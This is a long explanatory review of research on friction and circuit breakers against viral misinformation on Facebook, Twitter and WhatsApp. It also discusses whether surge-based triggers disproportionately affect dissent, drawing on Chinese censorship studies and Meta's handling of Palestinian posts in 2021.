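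A second group of researchers studied the break-glass measures because they suspected that the measures had distorted a well-known experiment. In that experiment, Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the normal algorithmic feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the results appeared in *Science* in 2023. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two thirds. The feed had no significant effect on polarization or on knowledge of the news.

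Readers could take this to mean that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm in the experiment was not the usual one. Facebook had introduced the emergency measures partway through the experiment, and the *Science* article did not report them. The volunteers with the chronological feed were therefore compared with people whose feed Facebook had temporarily changed to reduce misinformation.

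To estimate how much difference this made, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often users viewed links shared at least 100 times. They classified more than a thousand news outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than at other times in the year they examined. Ratings from another company, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

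The 24% fall was in poor outlets' share of news views, so views of misinformation may have fallen by a different amount. A share of 10%, for example, would fall to 7.6%, and that can happen partly because people view more news from good outlets. The share also includes accurate articles from poor outlets and leaves out false posts without links. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that false claims about the election may have surged in those weeks. If they did, the emergency measures had more to counteract, and their true effect was larger than 24%.

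The original article included the caveat that the results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used" for comparison. Bagchi and colleagues quote this but find it insufficient, because the ranking changed during the experiment and readers had no way of knowing. Their complaint seems fair. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feed as it was that autumn, but not for the feed at other times. Guess is also a co-author of the González-Bailón study, which appeared a few months after the objection and treats the emergency measures as a major influence on what people saw.

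In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. An algorithmic feed therefore had about 59 such posts for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same length. If the emergency measures had reduced the number in the algorithmic feed by 24%, the usual algorithm would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The measures would then account for a little under half of the difference, and the usual algorithm would still have shown 22% fewer such posts than the chronological feed.

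Even this calculation probably overstates the correction, because the fall began 40 days into a 91-day experiment. The two groups also defined untrustworthy sources differently. And some of the measures, such as the freeze on group comments, presumably affected users with either feed. Still, the calculation suggests that the objection weakens the finding but doesn't reverse it.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, published in *Science*, states in its abstract that the measures "systematically reduced" misinformation in the comparison group. The evidence is that the measures and the lower share of misinformation overlapped in time, but they did so only loosely. Facebook turned off many measures in early December and restored some in January, while the 24% is an average for the whole period up to 8 March. The circuit breaker was off for 88 of those 125 days, so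 it can hardly be the main reason for the lower share.

According to González-Bailón and colleagues, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023) found that the boost for credible news publishers after the election had minimal effects. Bandy and Diakopoulos looked at traffic from Facebook to news sites and at views of five prominent outlets. Bagchi and colleagues got a different result but say it is consistent with this one, because they measured average views per article across many more outlets. The estimated effect depends heavily on which outlets and measures researchers choose.

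### Taking reshares out of the feed

A second experiment from the same collaboration with Meta is more directly relevant to brakes. In Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, a random set of volunteers saw no reshared posts in their feeds for three months around the election. Of the roughly 14.6 million American users who saw an invitation to take part in the research, 193,880, or 1.3%, agreed. Volunteers with normal feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those without reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares therefore reduced the time they spent on Facebook by only about 5%, and they did not move to other platforms in significant numbers.

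Removing reshares left people with much less political news in their feeds, including less from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. The share of posts from friends fell by ten percentage points, and posts from groups filled most of the gap.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* also reports a clear fall in news knowledge among the volunteers without reshares. When the researchers weighted the results to represent all Facebook users, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, so it's uncertain whether the finding applies beyond the sample. A loss would make sense, because friends pass on real news as well as rumours. Any brake that stops reshares regardless of their content is likely to cause some of this loss.

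Iyer reports no detectable change in the volunteers' political polarization, judgements of whether factual claims were true, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence. This counts against the idea that slowing reshares would quickly change people's minds. Three months is a short time, though, and the volunteers could hear the same claims from television, friends and the rest of their feed.

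The experiment is a poor test of a circuit breaker. It removed every reshare, while a circuit breaker would restrict only a few posts, so it should cause a smaller loss of news. But the experiment changed only the volunteers' feeds, so false posts kept spreading among everyone else, including people around the volunteers. A circuit breaker would reduce a post's spread across the whole platform and could also prevent copies, replies and news coverage. Facebook was also running the break-glass measures for most of the three months, so the normal feeds used for comparison probably held fewer viral falsehoods than usual, which would make the effect of removing reshares look smaller.

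### Finding the effect of one measure

None of these studies can isolate the circuit breaker's effect. González-Bailón and colleagues compare periods in which Facebook changed many things at once. Bagchi and colleagues measure a fall that lasted long after the circuit breaker had ended, and the experiment without reshares tested a different measure. Statistics alone can't solve this, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of two measures that start and stop together. The circuit breaker, for instance, ended on the same day as Facebook's demotion of low-quality publishers.

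Facebook's records could separate them. The most useful date is 23 October, when the threshold dropped from 100x to 25x. Before then, a link from an unfamiliar website could pass 25x without restriction, but afterwards the brake applied. The brake never applied to links from established websites, so they show how links would have spread in those weeks without it.

To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose that before 23 October, links from unfamiliar sites gained another 60% in views in the day after they crossed 25x, and that afterwards they gained 40%. For established sites, the gain fell from 50% to 45%. Growth therefore fell by 20 percentage points for unfamiliar sites and 5 for established ones, so the estimated effect of the brake is the difference, a reduction of 15 points.

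Most other measures should cancel out, since they would affect both groups. One exception is that on 22 October Facebook stopped recommending pages with low quality scores or no score, and unfamiliar websites may well have had such pages. Researchers would need to exclude those pages or compare only links that spread by other routes.

To measure how the restrictions affected the spread of links, outsiders would need to know what the threshold measured, when each link crossed it and how many people viewed the link before and after. None of this is public. View counts alone would not be enough, because views also fall when people lose interest and share less. A brake on amplification should reduce the number of views a link gets for the same number of shares. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) studied how shares turn into views across 130,448 widely circulated links from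 2017 to 2022, using the same Meta dataset as Bagchi and colleagues. But the dataset doesn't identify which links Facebook restricted, and as of 2024 Meta had not updated it since 2022.

A randomized test would be better still. González-Bailón and colleagues find it hard to imagine one for the whole set of measures, which Facebook kept adjusting in response to events. A single brake would be much easier to test. Facebook could have exempted a random 5% of the links that crossed the threshold and compared them with the rest. It has evaluated single features before. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, published by the company's research arm, reports results for a feature that made sharing slightly harder in the News Feed.

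Facebook may already have some of the data needed to evaluate the circuit breaker. It reduced the circuit breaker to 75%, 50% and 25% in December, which could refer to either the strength of the demotion or the proportion of users affected. If the figures refer to users and Facebook chose those users at random, it could compare users with and without the circuit breaker during the same week. It would also have to check whether the restricted links were accurate, because no published study counts the circuit breaker's false positives.

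## What experiments and simulations show about friction in sharing

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button. Pressing it opened a box inviting users to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a quote tweet. Social Media Today pointed out that users could still leave the box empty and retweet as before, so the change only added a step. It applied to every tweet, so it was standing friction rather than a circuit breaker.

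The change is easier to study than Facebook's emergency measures because it had a clear starting date and anyone could see how many retweets a tweet received.

### Twitter's change to the retweet button

In *Sharing News Left and Right* (2024), the economists Ershov and Morales analyzed more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that retweets fell by over 15% on average when the prompt appeared.

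Twitter had hoped that people would think before sharing. If they did, retweets should have fallen most for outlets that often publish falsehoods. Ershov and Morales sorted the outlets with ratings from outside organisations and found no larger fall for the less factual ones. If anything, it was smaller. The prompt reduced sharing without making it more accurate, at least for news outlets. (The data leave out rumours that started with ordinary users, and a poor outlet's accurate stories count as low quality.)

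Retweets also fell more for left-wing outlets, by around 20%, than for right-wing ones, by only 5%. If each side's outlets had been getting 1,000 retweets an hour, the left would then get 800 and the right 950. The right's share would rise from 50% to 54%, although the rule was the same for everyone.

Ershov and Morales think the likely reason is that conservative users responded less to the prompt. They followed individual users who shared news and found that conservatives changed their behaviour significantly less than liberals did. Other explanations they considered, including bots, the tone of the tweets, how likely each tweet was to go viral and whether the outlet criticised big technology companies, did not account for the gap.

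The election itself could still have affected the two sides differently, so Ershov and Morales looked at college football teams' tweets, which had nothing to do with the campaign. Teams from mostly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than teams from Democratic ones, as one would expect if conservatives were ignoring the prompt. A county's vote is a rough guide to the politics of a team's fans, many of whom live elsewhere, but the result makes it less likely that election news explains the whole difference.

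It is unclear why conservatives responded less. Twitter had blocked the New York Post's laptop story only six days before the change, which may have made many of them less willing to follow its advice. If so, the same prompt might have a more even effect in another year or on another platform.

The change had effects outside Twitter too. Traffic from Twitter to the outlets' own websites fell, again more for liberal outlets.

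An earlier version of the study, Ershov and Morales (2021), also covered Facebook, which had reduced the visibility of some posts through its ranking algorithm. Sharing on Facebook fell relatively more for less factual outlets. Unlike a prompt on every tweet, which leaves the choice to users, an algorithm can single out particular sources.

Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reports that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26% across the whole service. The two combined fell by 20%, because retweets were far more common. These figures imply that about 94 of every 100 shares before the change were retweets and 6 were quotes. Afterwards there were about 72 retweets and 8 quotes, a loss of more than ten retweets for each quote added.

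Most of the new quotes added little. Twitter said that 45% of them contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters, and gave this as its reason for restoring the old button on 16 December. Social Media Today suggested that Twitter also would not have wanted people to share less.

Twitter also said the prompt had slowed misleading information by reducing sharing overall. That is presumably true, but anything else that reduced sharing overall would do the same.

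In the same weeks, Twitter turned off recommendations that showed users a stranger's tweet because someone they followed had liked it or followed its author. It found no statistically significant change in the prevalence of misinformation, and users discovered fewer new accounts, so it brought the recommendations back in November. The result is mildly discouraging for Simpson and Conner's circuit breaker, which would also limit amplification, though only for suspicious posts rather than for a whole class of recommendations. Because this change overlapped with the prompt, it may have caused some of the fall in retweets.

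### Blocked retweets and forwarding limits

Twitter sometimes restricted a single tweet, which is closer to what a circuit breaker does. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter’s policy against election-related misinformation in action* tracked one tweet by Donald Trump after Twitter disabled retweets of it. Retweeting stopped abruptly, but Trump's supporters began quoting the tweet instead. Most quotes had criticised Trump before the block, but afterwards they overwhelmingly supported the tweet and criticised Twitter.

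The response to one tweet by a president shows that limiting one form of sharing can push people into another, and that they may share more defiantly once they notice the limit. But this single case is a poor guide to how people treat other posts.

Twitter showed users a warning when they tried to share a tweet it had labelled as misleading. According to Bond (2020), Twitter reported 29% fewer quote tweets of labelled tweets and credited the warning. The labels themselves may also have contributed to the drop.

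WhatsApp stops users from forwarding any message to more than five chats at once, as Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues note in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), and it has a stricter one-chat limit for highly forwarded messages. In April 2020, WhatsApp said the five-chat limit had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. Later that month, it said the one-chat limit had cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%.

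Those are large falls, but WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages, so it doesn't know whether false messages declined more than true ones. It also can't tell when someone copies a text into a new message, which restarts the forwarding count. Researchers can join public groups and study what people post there, but private chats may be quite different.

A five-chat limit on forwarding works mainly by making mass forwarding tedious. It does not cap a message's total reach. If someone in each chat forwards the message to five new ones, the tenth round reaches about 9.8 million chats.

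In theory, forwarding limits may also improve accuracy. Jahn and colleagues cite a model by Matthew Jackson, Suraj Malladi and David McAdams in which capping how many times, or to how many people, users can forward a message raises the ratio of true to false messages. The model assumes that messages change each time someone passes them on, so longer chains accumulate more errors. This assumption fits rumours that people retell in their own words better than forwarded videos, which arrive unchanged.

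### Prompts before sharing

Facebook tested a prompt on links that mentioned Covid-19. When users in the treatment group pressed "Share", a box showed information about the website and a link to Facebook's Covid pages, and they could continue or go back. The control group shared as usual. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, by four Facebook employees, reports that users cancelled 46% of the shares that triggered the prompt. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

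The 46% probably overstates how many people reconsidered. Users pressed "Go back" only 4.5% of the time. In the other 41% of cases they clicked outside the box, which also cancelled the share, and some of them may just have been closing an unexpected window.

The prompt also became less effective with repetition. Among people who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth viewings. The rate levelled off around the fifth, so the prompt kept some of its effect after the novelty had gone.

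Views of posts that fact-checkers had rated false were 5.3% lower in the treatment group, and 12.9% lower for health links. Total views fell by only 0.4% and 1.5% respectively, so the prompt seems to have reduced views of false posts more than views of other posts. This is better than Twitter's result, perhaps because Facebook gave people information about the source.

But the test compared what users saw in their own feeds, while the prompt affected what they sent to others. The paper suggests that the full benefit would therefore be larger, since it would include friends who never received the post. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the people who saw the prompt saw fewer false posts themselves.

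*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompts in a randomized experiment with 3,501 American Twitter users during the 2022 midterm campaign. Participants saw four political tweets, two true and two false, and were asked whether they would like to share one. A control group went straight to the decision. The other groups first got either an extra confirmation click, a reminder that much false news was circulating, an offer of fact-checks of the two false tweets, or a request to judge each tweet's accuracy and political slant.

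The table applies the reported effects to the control group's sharing rates. It leaves the rate for true tweets at 30% where the researchers found no effect on them.

| What users met before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False tweets as a share of all those shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 30% | 48% |
| Extra click | 24% | 30% | 45% |
| Reminder about false news | 17% | 38% | 30% |
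| Offer of fact-checks | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| Request to judge the tweets | 14% | 30% | 32% |

The extra click, which is pure friction, had the smallest effect. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 700 people, and chance could produce a gap of nearly four points. The reminder worked much better and hardly reduced sharing overall. Guriev and colleagues estimate that it worked mostly by making people think about their reputation. Changes in beliefs about a tweet's accuracy had a negligible role in every treatment, even the fact-checks.

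The rise in sharing of true tweets may be partly due to the experiment's design. Participants could share only one of four tweets, so someone who decided against a false one could choose from two true ones instead. On a real feed, that person might share nothing. Half the tweets were also false, far more than most people see. Each person made the decision only once, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder's effect would wear off, as that of Facebook's prompt did.

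Twitter also prompted people to open an article before sharing it. In a December 2020 statement that 9to5Mac reproduced, Twitter said this "leads to more informed sharing" but gave no figures.

### What drives the results of the simulations

Experiments on individual users don't measure how small reductions in sharing compound as a post spreads. Simulations are designed to include this effect, but their results depend heavily on how they represent the friction.

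Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, built their model from 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories during the 2020 election. They divided the tweets into 454 bursts of activity and fitted the model to each one. The expected number of tweets in a five-minute interval is

E[y(t)] = exp(α + β × v(t − 1))

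where v is a measure they call virality, and α and β differ between bursts. In each interval, the model adds to v the logarithm of the total number of followers of everyone who has just tweeted about the story. Earlier virality fades as people lose interest.

To simulate a circuit breaker, the researchers reduced v by 10% four hours after a burst began, and the total number of tweets fell by 45%. Removing every tweet about the story at the same point reduced the total by 56%, so they conclude that a weak circuit breaker can reduce spread nearly as much as removal.

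The 10% brake has a larger effect than a 10% cut in audience, because v is calculated from logarithms. If the accounts that have just tweeted have a million followers between them, the natural logarithm of that total is about 13.8. Reducing it by 10% leaves 12.4, the logarithm of about 250,000. Leaving aside the virality carried over from earlier intervals, the brake is therefore equivalent to hiding the tweets from three quarters of the audience.

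The same paper simulates a 10% "nudge" by reducing each account's followers by 10%, from a million to 900,000 in this example. That lowered the total by 26%. The two interventions differ in strength, although they sound equal, so their results are little help in judging which works better.

The model's circuit breaker also has no trigger. It starts after a fixed delay on stories that analysts had already identified as misleading, and it affects every tweet about them. False positives therefore can't occur, and nobody can escape it by uploading a second copy.

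Bak-Coleman and colleagues' main result is for a combination of modest measures, since platforms would catch only some stories. A circuit breaker applies to 5% of cases after two hours, and the platform removes a fifth of those after four hours. Everyone receives the 10% nudge. Accounts that Twitter had banned by early 2021 stay banned, and verified or very large accounts lose access after their third misleading story. Together these measures reduced the total by 53%.

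Very little of that reduction can come from the circuit breaker. Even if it cut a story's tweets by 60%, using it on a random 5% of stories would lower the total by about 3%. The nudge and the bans must account for most of the rest.

Platforms have often been slower than these simulations assume. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) estimated that removing 61 viral Facebook posts prevented 22% of the engagement they would have received had they stayed up. For 3,782 other posts, the figure was 20.5%, because most of the audience had already reacted in both cases.

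The same figures are one of the better arguments for watching fast-spreading posts. Removal prevented an average of 7,289 engagements per viral post and 151 per other post. Viral posts were under 2% of the removals but accounted for over 40% of the engagement prevented. Reviewing them a few hours earlier would have prevented more engagement than speeding up thousands of other decisions.

A brake that starts late also misses many of the people it would help most. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (Tokita, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) tracked 139 popular news articles on Twitter, 37 of them false or misleading, and surveyed about 5,000 Americans to estimate who would believe each one. People likely to believe a false article tended to come across it earlier than people who weren't.

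Tokita and colleagues simulated common measures such as warning labels and making articles harder to share. These only modestly reduced exposure among people likely to believe the article, and had even less effect if they began more than a few hours after the first shares. The researchers acknowledge that they simplified by assuming that everyone who follows a sharer sees the article and that belief depends only on a person's politics.

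Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, found that Facebook had removed many anti-vaccine posts, but that engagement with the remaining ones repeatedly recovered. They explained this with a model in which people who lose a post or page look for another. They then used the model to simulate a virality circuit breaker, which stops a post at a fixed number of engagements unless a moderator approves it.

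A cap of 100 engagements per post reduced total engagement by 36% on pages and 22% in groups by the end of the simulation. Caps of 500 and 1,000 produced no lasting reduction. Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that the approach may not be practical, because moderators would have to review every post that reached 100 engagements.

The failure of the higher caps follows almost directly from the model's settings. The model draws each page's starting average of engagements per post from a range with a maximum of about 620, and individual posts vary only slightly around that average. A cap of 1,000 therefore affects almost no posts. Under the same settings, only about 3% of pages average more than 500 engagements per post, and about 28% average more than 100. Real engagement is far more uneven. Because the model lacks the rare, enormously successful posts that the caps are designed to limit,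 it can't properly test them.

Other assumptions favour the cap. In the model, no moderator ever approves a capped post, which is reasonable only because the model contains only anti-vaccine pages and groups. The model also assumes that readers look for other posts when moderators remove one, but not when the cap turns them away. If they did so in both cases, the 36% would presumably shrink.

Jahn and colleagues asked whether friction improves the quality of what people share, as well as reducing the amount. Their model has 1,000 simulated users who either write new posts or reshare posts from their feeds. Each post has separate scores for quality and for how engaging it is, and users normally favour the engaging ones. Friction stops a random fraction of reshares.

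Friction alone left average quality unchanged, as expected, because the model blocks reshares at random and assumes no link between quality and appeal. Still, the result matches what Ershov and Morales found on Twitter.

Jahn and colleagues then let users learn from prompts, such as a short quiz on the platform's rules. After a prompt, a user may choose posts by quality instead of appeal. Average quality rose by more than a third if every prompted user learned, and by less if only some did. Results were best when friction stopped about one reshare in ten, because more friction left users too few chances to apply what they had learned.

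The model assumes that a quiz can teach people to recognise quality, and this assumption most needs proof. Guriev and colleagues' reminder raised the share of true tweets without any teaching, which offers some support. However, Facebook's cancellation rate fell over time, which suggests that people may learn to dismiss a prompt instead.

The University of Copenhagen (November 2025) said the researchers' next step was a real-world test, preferably with a large platform and otherwise on a simulated one. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes several experiments on friction.

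### The studies compared

None of these studies tested a trigger based on volatility. Two of the interventions start when a post or message reaches a certain count, regardless of how quickly it gets there.

| Study | Intervention | Design | Effect on all sharing | Effect on false content | Triggered by a surge or always on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ershov and Morales | Prompt to quote instead of retweeting | Natural experiment, over 160,000 tweets | News outlets' retweets down over 15% | No larger fall for less factual outlets | Always on |
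| Twitter | The same prompt | Company's own figures | Down 20% | No separate figure | Always on |
| Twitter | Fewer recommendations from strangers | Company's own figures | No figure | No significant change | Always on |
| Election Integrity Partnership | Block on retweeting | Case study of one tweet | Retweets stopped | Supporters quoted the tweet instead | Neither; Twitter chose the tweet |
| Bond | Warning on labelled tweets | Company's own figures | No figure | Quote tweets of labelled tweets down 29% | Neither; needs a label |
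| WhatsApp's figures | Five-chat limit | Company's own figures | Forwards down 25% | Unknown | Always on |
| WhatsApp's figures | One-chat limit | Company's own figures | Highly forwarded messages down 70% | Unknown | Triggered by a count, at any speed |
| *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* | Prompt on Covid links | Randomized test, size not given | 46% of prompted shares cancelled | Views of posts rated false down 5% | Always on for one topic |
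| Guriev and colleagues | Extra click | Randomized, 3,501 people in five groups | No effect on true tweets | Sharing down 3.6 points | Always on |
| Guriev and colleagues | Reminder about false news | The same experiment | True tweets up 8.1 points | Sharing down 11.5 points | Always on |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Virality cut by 10% after four hours | Simulation | Not modelled | Down 45% | Neither; starts after a set delay |
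| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Modest measures combined | Simulation | Not modelled | Down 53% | Nudge always on, brake after a set delay |
| Tokita and colleagues | Labels and harder sharing | Simulation | Not modelled | Modest fall in exposure of likely believers | Neither; depends on time since first share |
| Broniatowski and colleagues | Cap of 100 engagements | Simulation | Not modelled | Down 36% on pages, 22% in groups | Triggered by a count, at any speed |
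| Jahn and colleagues | Random friction | Simulation | Down | Average quality unchanged | Always on |
| Jahn and colleagues | Friction with learning | Simulation | Down | Average quality up by over a third at best | Always on |

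## Whether surge triggers fall hardest on dissent

A rule that applies to everyone can still affect some people more than others. Twitter's prompt, for example, reduced retweets of left-wing outlets more than those of right-wing ones. Critics of triggers based on volatility expect them to affect protest disproportionately too.

The argument is that people who challenge a government or a police force often start with few followers, so their posts reach the public in a burst, when strangers begin to share them. The burst is usually tied to an event, such as a march or a vote, so a post that a platform holds for a day may come too late. If all this is true, slowing sudden bursts will harm dissenters more than other people, even if nobody intends it.

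The argument that surge triggers fall hardest on dissent has exceptions at each step, but it can still hold because it requires only that the triggers harm dissent disproportionately. Opposition parties and famous critics have large, steady audiences. Jokes, gossip and football results also spread in bursts, so most of what a surge trigger stopped would have nothing to do with dissent. Some protest videos remain powerful for years.

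### Keller's argument

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Keller considers a law that would set a numerical limit on how much platforms could amplify any item. The law might limit how many times users see the item or how fast its audience grows per hour. She argues that such a law would disproportionately affect important new posts, because breaking news is especially likely to cause sudden spikes. Her examples are the videos documenting the deaths of Philando Castile and George Floyd. Both were filmed by people without large followings. Castile's girlfriend live-streamed the aftermath of his shooting by a Minnesota police officer in 2016, and a teenager filmed the officer who knelt on Floyd's neck in Minneapolis in 2020.

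Keller also argues that the choice of limit determines which speakers are disadvantaged. A cap on total followers would hold back popular accounts, while limits on sudden popularity would, Keller writes, "keep the microphone in the hands of whoever already has it". For example, if no account could grow by more than 10% a day, an account with a million followers could add 100,000 in a day, while one with 100 followers could add only ten and would need about 97 days of maximum growth to reach a million.

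She says only that it is "not entirely clear" that such a rule would be neutral in its effects. She also thinks one could help contain clearly illegal material that is spreading very fast, though whether American law would allow it is a separate question. Her argument rests on reasoning and two famous examples rather than on data, and the cap she describes has no review that could release a post. A brake with a quick review might have delayed the Floyd video by only an hour.

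### The result depends on the trigger

Suppose a news outlet's posts usually get 50,000 interactions, and today one is heading for 100,000. A witness to a police beating, whose posts usually get 50, has uploaded a video that is heading for 20,000. The table shows when four possible triggers would stop each post.

| Trigger | Outlet's post | Witness's video |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 interactions | Stopped at 100,000 | Not stopped |
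| 10,000 interactions | Stopped at 10,000 | Stopped at 10,000 |
| Ten times usual reach | Not stopped | Stopped at 500 |
| Ten times usual reach and at least 50,000 interactions | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A fixed threshold of 100,000 stops the outlet's post but not the witness's. A threshold of ten times an account's usual reach does the opposite, because the outlet's post has only doubled its usual reach, while the witness's is on course for 400 times the usual.

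The relative threshold's error also blocks more interactions. It stops the witness's video at 500, with 97.5% of its interactions still to come, whereas the fixed threshold stops the outlet's post only after it has had all the interactions it was going to get.

Lowering the fixed threshold to 10,000 would stop both posts at the same point, but it would also trigger a review of almost every post from an outlet that usually gets 50,000 interactions. A platform would probably then exempt established outlets, leaving only the witness subject to the brake. Facebook's 2020 circuit breaker had a similar bias by design, since it could slow links to a new campaign's website but not to a well-known newspaper's.

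The combined trigger in the last row spares the witness, but it also lets any rumour reach nearly 50,000 interactions.

If the outlet posts a copy of the witness's video, a relative trigger lets that copy through. The public still sees the beating, so the main loss is the witness's control over how the story is told. But outlets are less likely to post the video where the press is hostile or afraid, which is where witnesses matter most.

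Keller's objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to Goodman and Kornbluh's trigger of 100,000 interactions in 12 hours, at least for posts of ordinary size. In the Facebook data from 2020, large posts by pages were about three times as likely as large posts by users to reach 100,000 views. A protest video that millions of people watch would still exceed that trigger, as well as the lower, local thresholds that Goodman and Kornbluh wanted for false voting notices.

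### How Chinese censors use bursts

The best evidence of what happens when censors watch for bursts of posts comes from China. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected about 11.4 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game.

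They compared two explanations of the censors' aim. The censors might have been removing criticism of the state, or they might have been removing anything that could bring people together for a protest or other joint action outside the government's control, even if it praised the government. The data supported the second explanation. Scathing criticism of leaders was no more likely to be removed than other posts, but a large increase in posts on a topic predicted censorship well when it was connected with collective action.

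Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013) describes two bursts of posts from the study, one after Ai Weiwei's arrest on 3 April 2011 and one after rumours of a change to the one-child policy. Many posts in the second burst opposed the policy. The magazine reports that the share of posts that censors removed rose to 50% or more after Ai's arrest but hardly changed during the second burst.

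King, Pan and Roberts (2014) followed this with an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened accounts on many Chinese sites, submitted texts with randomly assigned content, and checked from computers around the world which ones appeared. They also set up their own small site to study the censorship software and ask its support staff for advice. The results were consistent with a procedure in which censors notice a burst of posts, identify the event behind it, and delete the whole burst, including posts that support the government, if the event might lead to collective action. The researchers could not say whether anyone had laid down this procedure or whether it had emerged without a plan.

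In this system, censors use surges to decide where to look, then judge the subject to decide what to remove. A trigger based only on volatility would have stopped the posts about the one-child policy as well as those about Ai. The Chinese evidence is therefore weak support for the claim that surge triggers single out dissent by themselves. It better supports the worry that once a platform can detect surges and hold posts, whoever controls the review can choose which posts to remove by subject.

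The data are also old. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examines the main claim, that the censors' chief aim is to defuse collective action rather than to silence criticism.

### Delay as censorship

About two thirds of the Chinese sites in the 2014 study automatically held some posts before publication, mostly those containing certain keywords. Censors usually read the held posts within a day or two. This method was bad at picking out what the government wanted to stop, and the censors had to correct its mistakes by hand afterwards.

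But the delay itself has effects. King and colleagues describe a state that uses hundreds of thousands of people "to strategically slow the flow" of some kinds of information. Margaret Roberts, one of King's co-authors, developed the idea in her 2018 book *Censored*, which treats friction as a form of censorship distinct from fear. Friction works like a tax on information, in that determined people can get past it but most don't bother. It provokes less anger than an open ban because many people never realise that anyone has obstructed them.

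This comparison is awkward for anyone who favours mild brakes. A limit on recommendations that few users notice is attractive because it leaves the post up and causes little fuss, and friction suits a censor for the same reasons. The effect can also be large. If interest in an event halves every 12 hours, a post that appears two days late has missed about 94% of the interest.

### The 500-repost rule

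China also has a law under which criminal liability can depend on how many times people view or repost a statement. Defamation is a crime under Chinese law only in "serious circumstances". The Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2013) took effect on 10 September that year. Under it, these circumstances include cases where people have reposted a defamatory statement more than 500 times or viewed it more than 5,000 times.

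The rule differs from a circuit breaker because it punishes the author instead of slowing the post, and it has no time window, so a post that takes a year to collect 501 reposts also qualifies. But it is the clearest case of a state tying legal consequences to a measure of spread that doesn't depend on the speaker or the subject. Human Rights Watch's *China draconian legal interpretation threatens online freedom* (2013) warned in the week the rule took effect that its real targets were government critics and whistleblowers.

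In *Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment*, Li and Hallin (2024) examined how courts applied the interpretation in 554 judgments up to the end of 2021. In one of the first cases, Qin Zhihui, who worked for an online marketing company, went to prison for three years, partly for slandering a television host and a general in posts shared more than 500 times. Across all the cases, 58% of the victims were officials or others whom Li and Hallin grouped with the state, a broad category that includes village officials, employees of state companies and national heroes. Courts convicted in 95.3% of the cases that state prosecutors brought.

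Those totals include 226 prosecutions for breach of the peace, which don't legally depend on the number of reposts. The 256 defamation cases that individuals brought themselves are a better comparison, because officials and ordinary people relied on the same threshold. Officials obtained a conviction in 59% of their cases and ordinary people in 17%. Some of this gap may be due to the content of the posts, since many ordinary plaintiffs were pursuing personal quarrels.

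An author also can't control how many people repost something. An enemy could push a critical post past the threshold by buying a few hundred fake reposts. Li and Hallin cite objections that the thresholds are arbitrary and that clicks are hard to verify.

### Palestinian posts in May 2021

The best-documented case outside China of a platform slowing posts because of their spread during a protest is from May 2021. Demonstrations against the eviction of Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah district of East Jerusalem had grown into fighting between Israel and Hamas, and many Palestinian users complained that their posts were reaching fewer people. Meta had the consultancy BSR review what had happened, on the Oversight Board's recommendation, and the findings came out in September 2022.

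The review gives three possible reasons for the drop in reach. Meta had introduced break-glass measures for the region to reduce the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content, whatever it was about. Some accounts had lost visibility as a penalty, in some cases because moderators had wrongly removed their posts. Two bugs had also affected Instagram stories around the world on 5 and 6 May.

In another mistake, Meta hid #AlAqsa from search results on Instagram and Facebook. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. A worker in Meta's outsourced operations had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added the hashtag to a list of blocked hashtags.

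Of these measures, only the limit on reshared posts was based on how posts spread. BSR describes it as responding to repeated resharing rather than speed, so it resembles a depth trigger more than a surge trigger. It could have hurt one side more even if the code was unbiased. Suppose reshared posts account for 60% of one movement's views and 30% of its opponents'. Halving the views of reshared posts would reduce the movement's total views by 30% and its opponents' by 15%.

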